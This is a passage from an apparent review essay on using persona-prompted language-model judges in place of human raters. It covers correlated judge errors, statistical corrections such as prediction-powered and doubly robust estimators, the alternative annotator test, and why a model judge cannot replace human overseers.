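The number of effective votes from k judges with an average correlation of φ is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, the number approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

The formula leaves out any bias the judges share on every item. If all nine score half a point too low, their average is also half a point too low, however many effective votes they have. The panel in Song and colleagues' experiment had this problem.

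The example comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine judges were different models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two data sets, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose the more likely of two explanations. The majority vote of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

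On the first data set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it looks.

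The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three data sets, though a developer needs labeled data to know which model is best. On the first data set, the average model was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel was better than a judge picked at random.

Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Having the models reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

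Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 people's answers. Nine such labels would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 votes, roughly twice the figure for nine models. However, random draws break the link between a person's answers to different items. Real people who share a habit of reading sentences in a certain way would repeat each other's errors, so nine actual raters could be worth less.

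Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on samples from the same three data sets and still got only about two effective votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the distribution of people's labels, which matters more when people disagree. A larger random sample of people gives a more accurate estimate of that distribution, so the researchers calculated how many random human labels per item would be as accurate as all 32 models.

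| Data set | Nine models: effective votes | Nine models: accuracy | Best of the nine: accuracy | 32 models: effective votes | 32 models: equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 1.97 | 2.30 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.23 | 3.75 |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.00 | 3.45 |

The 32 models captured the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four people would. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since Li and colleagues project a limit of four human labels or fewer on every data set.

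They also had a separate panel of 32 models judge whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, a task closer to those where developers use demographic personas. The panel was worth 1.68 effective votes and about 1.5 human labels.

Choosing judges for their differences helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that made different errors. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the replacements were individually less accurate. The gains may be smaller on new items, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items.

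### When the personas share a model

Neither of these studies used personas, and nearly all the judges were different models. We might infer that personas on a single model would share even more errors, because they have the same training and knowledge. Kohli notes that personas could in principle change the correlations, and the tests of rewording don't rule this out, because all nine judges received the same new wording. Nobody checked whether giving each judge a different wording would make their errors less alike.

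We can roughly estimate the correlation between the errors of the political personas described earlier from how often they disagreed, because two judges on a yes-or-no task disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Civelli and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-70B imply that personas from different political corners disagreed on about 7% of the general hate-speech comments. Each was right about 78% of the time, so with independent errors they would have disagreed on about 34%. The error correlation is therefore 1 − 7/34, or about 0.79. Personas from the same corner judged slightly more alike.

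If that estimate is right, the model's 400 personas together were worth only about 1.25 effective votes. This figure is rough because it is calculated from published averages for one fairly old model, but it is well below the two effective votes that panels of different models provide.

On posts attacking political groups, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.46 and roughly 2.2 effective votes. The personas disagreed more here largely because they were more lenient toward attacks on their opponents. A panel with equal numbers from each side could cancel some of that bias, but a panel with more personas from one side would keep part of it, and the higher number of effective votes would not reveal it.

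Sarumi and colleagues found that raising the temperature can also make personas disagree more. But sampling the same judge repeatedly can produce random disagreement without personas. A persona panel should therefore have to outperform an equal number of samples from a judge with no persona.

### Steadier scores and more kinds of fault

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, made almost exactly this comparison. They created 32 personas, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different Big Five personalities, ages, occupations and levels of expertise. Each persona had its own conversation with GPT-5.4 on 15 tasks, such as solving a technical problem or getting health information, then scored the answers and listed faults. They repeated the experiment with GLM-5 judging DeepSeek V3.2.

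They measured the reliability of the scores by the share of variation in the panel's averages that reflected real differences between tasks rather than noise from the judges. For one Sonnet persona it was 0.29, for eight it was 0.77 and for all 32 it was 0.93. This looks like a success for diversity, but averaging noisy scores would have produced it anyway. A standard formula predicts the reliability of k judges from that of one:

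reliability of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.29, the formula gives 0.77 for eight judges and 0.93 for 32. When Jung and Na removed the personas, reliability followed almost the same curve, rising from 0.30 to 0.93 as the panel grew to 32 identical agents.

Highly reliable scores can still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that all the personas could share a bias inherited from the model, such as a preference for long answers, and that this measure wouldn't detect it.

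The personas also didn't behave like people with settled standards. When all 32 judged one task twice, a persona's first score did not predict its second (a correlation of 0.003). Differences between personas explained at most 1% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from the particular combination of persona and task, or from chance.

The personas' scores also varied less than people's. Jung and Na had 43 people talk to GPT-5.4 and score it on the same scale from 0 to 1. Two people's scores for a task differed by 0.201 on average, while two personas' scores differed by 0.143. A person's score and a persona's differed by 0.188, so the researchers reasonably conclude that a persona's score is about as close to a person's as another person's would be.

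Finding faults requires a larger panel than scoring does. Eight personas reached 82% of the full panel's reliability but found only 42% of the distinct faults that all 32 found. The researchers compare this to counting species in a forest, where a few visits reveal the common species but finding the rare ones takes many more. The identical agents again showed nearly the same pattern. The number of distinct faults grew in proportion to panel size raised to the power of 0.67 without personas and 0.69 with them.

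A smaller experiment, with eight agents on each of three tasks, suggests that detailed personas do increase the number of observations.

| Panel | Observations per conversation | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Different detailed personas | 13.2 | 0.087 |
| One persona repeated | 12.8 | 0.151 |
| Different simple personas | 9.0 | 0.160 |
| No personas | 8.6 | 0.164 |

Most of the gain seems to come from using a detailed persona rather than from variety, because repeating one persona eight times worked nearly as well as using eight different ones. Besides naming an identity, the detailed version had the model keep a diary during the conversation and track the persona's trust, frustration and patience, which may have prompted it to write down more. Simple personas added very little. The different detailed personas also gave the most uniform scores, which is useful for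 a stable measurement but odd for a panel meant to represent different viewpoints.

Expertise made a clearer difference. The eight expert personas reported 114 categories of fault, compared with 60 for the seven novices. In one example, the expert described the technical details of a timeout problem in the first message, while the novice only said that timeouts kept happening. The expert's version gave GPT-5.4 more opportunities to fail. Another model, which was not told which persona had led each conversation, later scored the experts' conversations slightly lower as well.

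In most of the studies covered so far, every persona saw the same text, so a persona could change only the interpretation. Here it also changed the evidence, because different personas led to different questions. Persona panels may therefore be useful for testing chatbots, but Jung and Na didn't verify that the reported faults were real, so some of the experts' extra categories may be false alarms.

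## Can persona ratings be combined with human ratings to give a valid estimate?

A persona's ratings can be useful even if many of them are wrong, as long as someone measures the error. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's replies its users would consider safe. Personas can rate every reply cheaply, and people can rate a few hundred of the same replies to measure the personas' average error. The developer can then treat the persona ratings as predictions and use the human ratings to correct the estimated share.

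Combining persona ratings with human ratings gives valid estimates of averages, provided that the human raters include every kind of person the developer wants to describe. So far, though, adding personas seems to reduce the number of human ratings needed only slightly, because persona ratings are only loosely related to people's.

### Correcting the judge's average

The basic method is called prediction-powered inference. A judge rates a large set of items, people rate a small random sample, and the developer adds the judge's average error on the sample to its average rating:

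estimate = average judge rating on the large set + average of (human rating − judge rating) on the sample

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second term removes the judge's average error, but only if people rated a random sample of the cases the developer cares about. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the data usually can't confirm that the sample is random, so researchers have to justify that assumption by how they chose the cases.

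A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) deals with this by multiplying the judge's ratings by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human average. The method picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets a weight close to 0.

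### When the raters are not a random sample

Raters are rarely a random sample of the people a developer wants to describe. In DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, 64.7% of raters had a college degree, compared with 38.0% of the US population. Some people also drop out or fail quality checks. DICES excluded 19 of 123 raters who failed attention checks, and 104 of 1,500 PRISM participants completed the background survey but never rated anything.

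Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose an estimator that corrects for both problems. It has four steps:

1. A judge rates every item in the persona of a particular rater, both for the sample that people rated and for the target population.
2. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict a human rating from the persona's rating, the rater's characteristics and a numerical summary of the text. The average of its predictions for the target population is the first estimate.
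3. A second model gives each human rating a weight, which is higher for kinds of raters and texts that are scarce in the sample and for raters who were likely to drop out.
4. The weighted average of the first model's errors in the sample is added to the first estimate.

In symbols, the weight is ω / π. Here ω is how common that kind of rater and text is in the target population divided by how common it is in the sample, and π is the probability that such a rater completes the rating. The estimate is then

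estimate = average prediction in the target + average of weight × (human rating − predicted rating) in the sample

The second average covers everyone who was asked, and people who gave no rating count as zero.

The persona's own rating never enters the estimate directly. If personas of older people always rate a point too high, the model in step 2 can learn to subtract a point, and if their ratings are worthless, it can learn to give them no weight. Guerdan and colleagues also split the sample into five parts and measure errors only on the part the models didn't train on, because errors measured on the training data would look too small.

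In an invented example, the first model predicts that the target population would call 80% of replies safe. Half of that population is young, compared with 75% of the sampled raters. Everyone completes the ratings, so only age affects the weights.

| | Young | Old | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (human minus predicted) | −0.06 | −0.18 | |
| Share of sampled raters | 75% | 25% | −0.09 |
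| Share of target population | 50% | 50% | −0.12 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 2 | |

Without weights, as in ordinary prediction-powered inference, the correction is 0.75 × (−0.06) + 0.25 × (−0.18), or −0.09, and the estimate is 0.71. Weighting each older rater three times as much as each young one changes the correction to −0.12 and the estimate to 0.68. The unweighted estimate is too high because the model overestimates older people's ratings more than young people's, and the sample has too few older people.

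### What "doubly robust" means

A doubly robust estimator is right if either its weights or its model is right. In the example, suppose the first model were worse and predicted 0.90 instead of 0.80, with errors of −0.16 for the young and −0.28 for the old. The weighted correction would be −0.22 and the estimate would still be 0.68, because the weights are right. If the weights are wrong but the model's errors average zero within each age group, the correction is zero whatever weight each group gets, and the estimate is again right. The estimate of 0.71 was wrong because both the weights and the model were wrong.

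In practice, both models will be somewhat wrong. The estimate's error depends roughly on the product of their errors, so two fairly good models can produce a very good estimate. However, one good model is not enough for the proof that the confidence intervals are valid. The proof requires both models to improve as the data grow, and the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of cases in the target sample.

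The method also rests on assumptions about the raters:

- People with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text alike, on average, in the sample and in the target population.
- Among such people, those who complete a rating don't differ in their opinions from those who drop out.
- Every kind of rater and text in the target population has some chance of appearing in the sample with a completed rating.

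The second assumption could easily fail when the material is upsetting. If the people most disturbed by a conversation quit before rating it, the remaining ratings will make the conversation look safer than it is. Weighting by age, race and education won't fix this if the people who quit match those who stay on all three. An estimate from human ratings alone would have the same bias.

### Testing the estimator

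Guerdan and colleagues compared estimators by average error and coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value. For 95% intervals, that share should be 95%. They varied how far the sample differed from the target, how many raters dropped out and how good the persona ratings were.

| Estimator | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: coverage | PRISM: error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: error | DICES: coverage |
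|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings only | 0.37 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Human ratings only | 0.73 | 6% | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Human ratings, reweighted | 0.48 | 0% | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI++ | 0.69 | 3% | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 0.03 | 100% | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The PRISM scale runs from 1 to 100 and the DICES scale from 1 to 4. The doubly robust estimator had the smallest error and the best coverage on all three datasets, although its coverage on DICES fell short of the intended 95%. Human ratings alone had poor coverage on DICES even though their estimates were off by only 0.10 points, because their confidence intervals were too narrow to include the true value.

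Much of the data was simulated. In the synthetic test, the researchers simulated everything, including the raters. The PRISM test used real conversations, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. Only the DICES test used ratings from people. In all three main tests, the researchers made the persona ratings by adding errors to the human ratings (or their simulated substitutes).

This means the comparison with persona ratings alone can't be used to judge real personas. One of the added errors was a constant shift, usually a tenth of the scale. On PRISM that is about 10 points, almost exactly the error in the table, so the size of the personas' bias was in effect chosen in advance.

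They also tested DICES with real persona ratings from GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The correlation with human ratings was only 0.23 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.43 (GPT-5), compared with usually 0.6 for the simulated ratings. The doubly robust estimator still had much better coverage than RePPI, a newer version of prediction-powered inference, with all four models. This is the most encouraging result for real personas, since the estimator kept its advantage even when persona ratings matched human ratings quite poorly.

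Coverage also depends on how the estimator calculates its weights. A simpler version, which modeled ω and π separately and then divided ω by π, had coverage of only 32% on DICES. The version in the table avoids this division, which can magnify small errors in π, by learning the ratio directly.

The DICES experiment tests the correction for differences in texts more than the correction for differences in raters. The sample consisted of conversations with one type of harm and the target of conversations with several, which changed the data more than the difference in raters did. The experiment also didn't use the same model's ratings without a persona as a predictor, so it can't show whether the personas contributed anything that those ratings would not have.

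### Sending human raters where the judge fails

A developer who hasn't collected human ratings yet can choose whom to ask. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates a separate average for each demographic group and collects more ratings from groups where the judge does badly.

For each task, they used 200 of the 1,000 available ratings. They drew the first 100 at random and trained a model to predict the judge's squared error from the rater's demographics. They drew the rest in three batches, favoring groups with large predicted errors and updating the model after each batch. They then applied PPI++ within each group, weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. A rating with a 40% chance of selection counts a quarter as much as one with a 10% chance, so the extra ratings from favored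 groups don't distort the average.

The table compares this with choosing all 200 at random, for the group where the judge did worst on each task. The judge was GPT-5.2 for politeness and offensiveness and GPT-OSS-120B for sarcasm. Errors are in percentage points.

| Task and group | Ratings from group: random | Ratings from group: adaptive | Coverage: random | Coverage: adaptive | Error: random | Error: adaptive | Error: persona only |
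|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 85% | 95% | 13.6 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 90% | 95% | 5.6 | 5.2 | 28.4 |
| Sarcasm, Black raters | 22.9 | 31.7 | 95% | 100% | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.8 |

The method doesn't reduce the number of human ratings in these tests, which is always 200. It gives the hardest group 19% to 38% more ratings, leaving fewer for the others. The gains for the hardest groups are small, and with only 20 trials, a single trial changes coverage by 5 points. Estimates for the other groups got worse, and the error averaged over all groups on the same demographic attribute was higher with adaptive sampling on every task (7.1 points instead of 6.4 on politeness, 6.0 instead of 3.9 on offensiveness and 9.5 instead of 8.6 on sarcasm). Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for improving estimates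 for particular groups, not the average.

By contrast, correcting the judge with human ratings greatly reduced the error on offensiveness, however the researchers chose those ratings. For people over 50, the error fell from 28.4 points with personas alone to between 5 and 6 points.

The "true" averages are also uncertain. A random fifth of the politeness ratings included about nine from people over 50, so the full set had only about 46. The study treated the average of those ratings as the truth. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the average is weak evidence of how older people in general would rate politeness.

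Adaptive sampling doesn't necessarily help the group a developer is worried about. Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas fit Black raters worst on offensiveness, yet adaptive sampling collected an average of only 6.8 offensiveness ratings from them, compared with 9.0 under random sampling. The error model relies on a small first sample, so it can easily miss a problem in a group with few raters in that sample. A developer who already knows which group matters could set a minimum number of raters for it.

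The method also doesn't help if the judge's error is about the same for every group. Mehrotra and colleagues found no reliable difference in the judge's error between groups in two more data sets, one on irony and one on hate speech about Brexit. They didn't run the method on either data set. Before using the method, they advise checking the first random batch for such differences.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to ranking language models. It corrects a judge's predictions with human preferences and reweights those preferences to account for how the pairs of models were chosen. It also weights the judge separately for each pair, so the judge's predictions can count towards the estimate for some pairs and not for others.

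### How many human ratings can a persona replace?

How many fewer human ratings are needed depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's ratings and people's. If the human raters are a random sample, the judge has rated a very large number of items and its ratings have the best possible weight, then n human ratings combined with the judge's give as precise an average as n / (1 − ρ²) human ratings alone. With the correlations that Guerdan and colleagues found for real personas, 100 human ratings would give the precision of about 106 when combined with GPT-4o mini's ratings and 123 when combined with GPT-5's.

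In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) measured gains of about this size, though for survey answers rather than judgments of texts. GPT-4o mini and three smaller open-weight models answered questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, using personas based on people's demographics and earlier answers. The personas' estimates were off by an average of 51% of the true value, which fell to 5% after correction with 100 human answers.

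Nearly all the improvement came from the human answers. Adding the personas to those 100 answers made the estimate about as precise as 107 human answers would have been on average, and between 101 and 114 depending on the question. Without the personas, the standard error would have been only about 3% larger. When the researchers gave the personas full weight instead of tuning the weight, the combined estimate was less precise than the human answers alone, equivalent to having about 64 of them.

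A judge without a persona has done much better on a different kind of task. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used Claude 3 Sonnet to estimate how many of the top four search results were relevant. Adding its judgments to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations alone would have achieved. People probably agree more about whether a search result is relevant than about whether a joke is offensive, which makes their ratings easier for the judge to predict.

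Developers therefore have good reason to look for the best predictor, whether or not it uses a persona. Without correction, personas made the group averages less accurate for six of the eight models that Mehrotra and colleagues tested on offensiveness, and for four of the eight on politeness. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average error on offensiveness was 28.9 points without a persona, 48.4 with one, and 5.3 when the prompt contained ten examples of real ratings instead of a persona. Such examples gave the smallest error on offensiveness for seven of the eight models.

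*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that persona attributes help predict survey answers only if they are correlated with those answers. Age, for example, might help with one question but not another. Letting a language model choose the attributes worked no better than choosing them from human survey data.

Human ratings used to improve a judge shouldn't also be used to correct it. If a developer rewrites a persona prompt until the judge's ratings match 200 human ratings, as Atil and colleagues did, and then measures the judge's error on the same 200, the error will look smaller than it is on new items. The correction will then be too small and the confidence interval too narrow. Krsteski and colleagues found that, when human answers are limited, it is better to use most of them for the correction than for training the model.

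### Valid averages, unreliable verdicts

These methods don't make individual verdicts more reliable. In the invented example, the developer learns that the target population would call about 68% of replies safe, but not which ones. Subtracting 0.12 from every prediction wouldn't help, because the predictions may be far too high for some replies and too low for others. A corrected average is enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to decide whether to remove a particular comment or how to grade a particular essay.

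The doubly robust estimator could in principle estimate how divided a group is, because the theory behind it also covers variances and percentiles. But Guerdan and colleagues tested it only on averages.

Small groups are a problem for every method here. If older people make up 2% of the sample but half the target population, each older rater gets a weight of 25, and a few unusual people can decide the result. The judge is also least able to help when human ratings are scarce. According to Song, Kluger and colleagues, when ratings are normally distributed, PPI++ is more precise than n human ratings alone only if the judge's correlation with people is above 1/√(n − 2). With nine raters, about the number over 50 in the random politeness samples, the correlation would have to be above 0.38. Of the four models whose personas were tried on DICES, GPT-5 would have a high enough correlation, but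 GPT-4o mini would need at least 21 raters.

A persona's ratings can't be corrected without human raters from the group it represents. If only young people had rated the replies in the example, the correction would have been −0.06 and the estimate 0.74. The confidence interval might have been narrow, and nothing in the data would have shown that the estimate was 6 points too high.

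## Can a persona-prompted judge stand in for a human overseer?

Human ratings can correct the averages that a persona-prompted judge estimates, but a human overseer does more than estimate averages. An overseer catches wrong or harmful outputs, represents the people the system affects, checks the system independently, and has the authority to make decisions and answer for them. A language model judge can catch some bad outputs and estimate what a group thinks, but a persona often adds little to either and cannot make the judge independent or give it authority.

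### What each job needs

To catch harmful outputs, a judge has to tell them apart from harmless ones. Expert personas seem mostly to change how strict the judge is, rather than how well it makes this distinction. A developer can adjust strictness more directly in the rubric.

When an overseer's role is to represent a group, a judge with a demographic persona only predicts how members of that group would rate something, and its prediction is sometimes less accurate than the same judge's rating without a persona. Even a perfect prediction covers only the question the developer thought to ask. Blind people asked to rate a chatbot's replies for offensiveness might say the real problem is that it keeps giving them directions they can't use. The developer wouldn't learn this from a judge that only returns a number from 1 to 5.

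A judge is an independent check only if it tends not to make the same mistakes as the system it judges. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. If the same model is prompted to judge that advice as a pharmacist, it will probably approve it, because the persona doesn't change what the model learned about the medicines. Using a different model as the judge helps, but different models also share many errors.

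A human head of safety has authority from an organization or a law to stop a release, and can lose the job if a bad one goes out. Telling a model "You are the head of safety" gives it neither that authority nor anything to lose. A company could let the judge's verdict block a release automatically, but the people who set that up would still be responsible for what happened.

### The alternative annotator test

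Developers who want to replace raters with a judge usually report how often the two agree, but there is no obvious level at which agreement becomes good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual raters instead. At least three people and the judge rate the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then has six steps:

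1. Leave out one rater, say Ruth.
2. For each item, calculate how well Ruth's rating matches the remaining raters' ratings, and how well the judge's rating matches them. With labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", this is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge matched them at least as well as Ruth did, and the share on which Ruth matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count for both.
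4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ruth's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The judge wins against Ruth if the data support

ρ(judge) > ρ(Ruth) − ε

where each ρ is a share from step 3. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.

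Suppose there are 100 replies. The judge matches the remaining raters better than Ruth on 14, Ruth matches them better on 10, and they tie on 76. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 90% and Ruth's is 86%. That four-point lead could easily be luck. But with an ε of 0.1, the test only requires evidence that the judge isn't 10 or more points behind Ruth, and these results provide it (p is about 0.003).

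A judge can therefore pass without being better than the raters. With an ε of 0.2 and enough items, it can win against an expert whose share is 10 points higher than its own. That may be sensible when experts are expensive, but less so when mistakes are dangerous.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models and ten data sets. GPT-4o, with no worked examples in its prompt, passed on six of the data sets. No model passed on comparisons of chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a task. Every model tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about color, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

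The original test requires the same people to rate the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The new version repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings of each, swaps one of the three for the judge's, and measures agreement before and after. The judge passes if the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than a set amount, normally 10%.

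They ran the test with 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. This rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

One of the data sets, a collection of small photographs, also had correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average rater passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So the test seems to work well when there is a right answer and most raters know it.

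Neither study tested persona prompts. A passing result applies only to the judge, prompt, and kind of material tested, so a developer who adds a persona has to run the test again.

### Passing without catching anything

In one of the original study's ten data sets, raters scored how consistent news summaries are with the articles they summarize, and they gave 89% of the summaries the top score of 5. Mistral-7B passed on consistency, apparently because it also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge giving every summary a 5 would pass too, although it would never catch an inconsistent one.

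Harmful outputs are usually rare as well, so a judge could pass the ordinary test and still be useless for safety review. The researchers address this by giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that the few bad summaries count as much as the many good ones. Anyone using the test for safety should do the same and also report the share of harmful outputs the judge missed.

The test is also poorly suited to assessing representation. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label or, on a numerical scale, the average rating, so it would never express a minority's view. They suggest giving more weight to raters from minorities, or to cases where a single rater flags a problem, but a developer has to choose those weights.

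On the DICES safety ratings, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed when compared with all the raters together. When the researchers required a pass in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma 3 12B passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed with Latinx raters. A failure means that the researchers couldn't rule out a meaningful loss of agreement, which is weaker than proof that these models misjudge what Latinx people consider unsafe. But a developer who ran only the pooled test would have had no reason to check individual groups. A good experiment would be to give the three models a Latinx persona and repeat the test.

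Agreement among the DICES raters was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend their test. In their simulations, a judge answering at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

Agreement between a judge and human raters can't establish that their judgments are independent, because it doesn't reveal errors they share. If both accept a false answer that sounds confident, they will agree on it perfectly. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) adds that answers can correlate even when different processes produce them. For example, a judge might agree with people about insults because it detects certain words, then miss an insult that contains none of them.

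### Why replace people at all?

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to use models in place of human participants, in fields from AI development to market research. The reasons given included speed or scale (14 proposals), cost (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting people from harm (6). One proposal estimated that a model cost about a thirtieth as much as crowd workers.

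One serious reason to use a model judge in safety review is to spare people from reading threats and abuse all day. Another is consistency, since people get tired and misread guidelines. A model judge can apply the same prompt to a million replies, though its verdicts still vary between runs.

It would also be unfair to compare judges with an ideal human who knows what everyone thinks, because people often guess badly about other groups. Strangers who read a person's profile predicted that person's answers about as poorly as GPT-4 did.

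*From Fallback to Frontline* makes the most careful argument for substitution. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of women would find a comment toxic. A woman's own rating is authentic, but she is only one woman, and the next might disagree. The expected squared error from using a single rating is therefore the variance of opinion within the group. A model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus the variance of its own answers. The model is the better guide if

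bias² + variance of the model's answers < variance of opinion within the group

The researchers tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. They asked GPT models to estimate the percentage of women who would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

Matching the average of four women is easier than it sounds. Suppose 70% of women would find a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Averaging four women's answers reduces this to about 0.05, which is a typical error of 23 percentage points, and a model could be that far off and still do as well. The result is useful to a developer who can afford only four ratings, but it doesn't show that the model predicts women's ratings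 accurately. The human average also keeps getting closer to the true share as raters are added, while asking a biased model again doesn't remove its bias.

The result also doesn't support using personas, because the researchers asked the models to estimate a percentage, not to answer as a woman. Developers who want a group's average opinion may do better to ask the model to estimate it directly.

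The same study found that GPT-OSS-120B's error on DICES grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. So a model may come close to a group's average mainly by knowing what people in general find toxic, while missing how the group differs. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. The reasoning tended to shift from predicting people's reactions to applying a definition of toxicity.

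### The case against substitution

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in a simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. People typically choose 17, which involves thinking a few steps ahead about what the other player will do, but most of the models usually chose 19 or 20.

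The researchers then collected answers from 143 Americans and gave the models personas based on those people's gender, age, race, income, religion and other details. The personas did not make the models' answers more varied or more like the human ones. Of all the methods they tried, only fine-tuning GPT-4o on the original players' answers produced a distribution of answers statistically indistinguishable from the human one.

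A defender of substitution can fairly reply that the result comes from old models playing a strategy game, and that predicting a group's average is easier than reproducing the full range of its answers. It is unclear how much the result tells us about judging offensive comments in 2026.

Earlier studies had found that models played the beauty contest, a famous game, at least as cleverly as people do. Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the rules of the beauty contest and the shekel game. The models could recite the beauty contest's rules 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never the shekel game's. They may have looked human in the beauty contest partly because they had read about it. Judges could look good for the same reason, since many tests use public data sets that may have been in their training data. An overseer is most valuable when something new goes wrong, so developers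 should test a judge on new, unpublished material that people have rated.

Agnew and colleagues raise practical problems too. For example, attitudes change after a model is trained, so its picture of public opinion becomes outdated. But their main argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate persona. They think participation should give people some power over the technology that affects them. A human participant can refuse to answer, withdraw their data, complain, or report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist. A developer who replaces that person with a persona gets an opinion without giving up any power. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the people replaced belong to groups that researchers have excluded or exploited before.

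Most raters don't have much power anyway. Someone paid to label 200 comments doesn't write the moderation policy and may never learn what the labels were for. Agnew and colleagues also criticize participation this shallow, so I think their argument is much stronger against simulating a consultation than against automating routine labeling.

Even so, a human rater can quit or go public, and a developer who hires no raters will have none to point out that the question was badly chosen.

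Agnew and colleagues also argue that research depends on a kind of shared understanding. A researcher who sees that someone rated a reply 2 out of 5 can imagine being in that person's place and ask what bothered them. When a model gives the rating, the researcher can't assume that a similar reaction produced it. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to know why a reply hurts people and how to fix it, but little to one who only needs a prediction and has checked it against real ratings.

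The two sides are closer on practical questions than they first appear. Agnew and colleagues accept that the models' technical failings don't weaken the case for sparing people from harm. *From Fallback to Frontline* accepts that in high-stakes cases, letting the people affected decide directly may matter more than statistical accuracy.

### What European law requires

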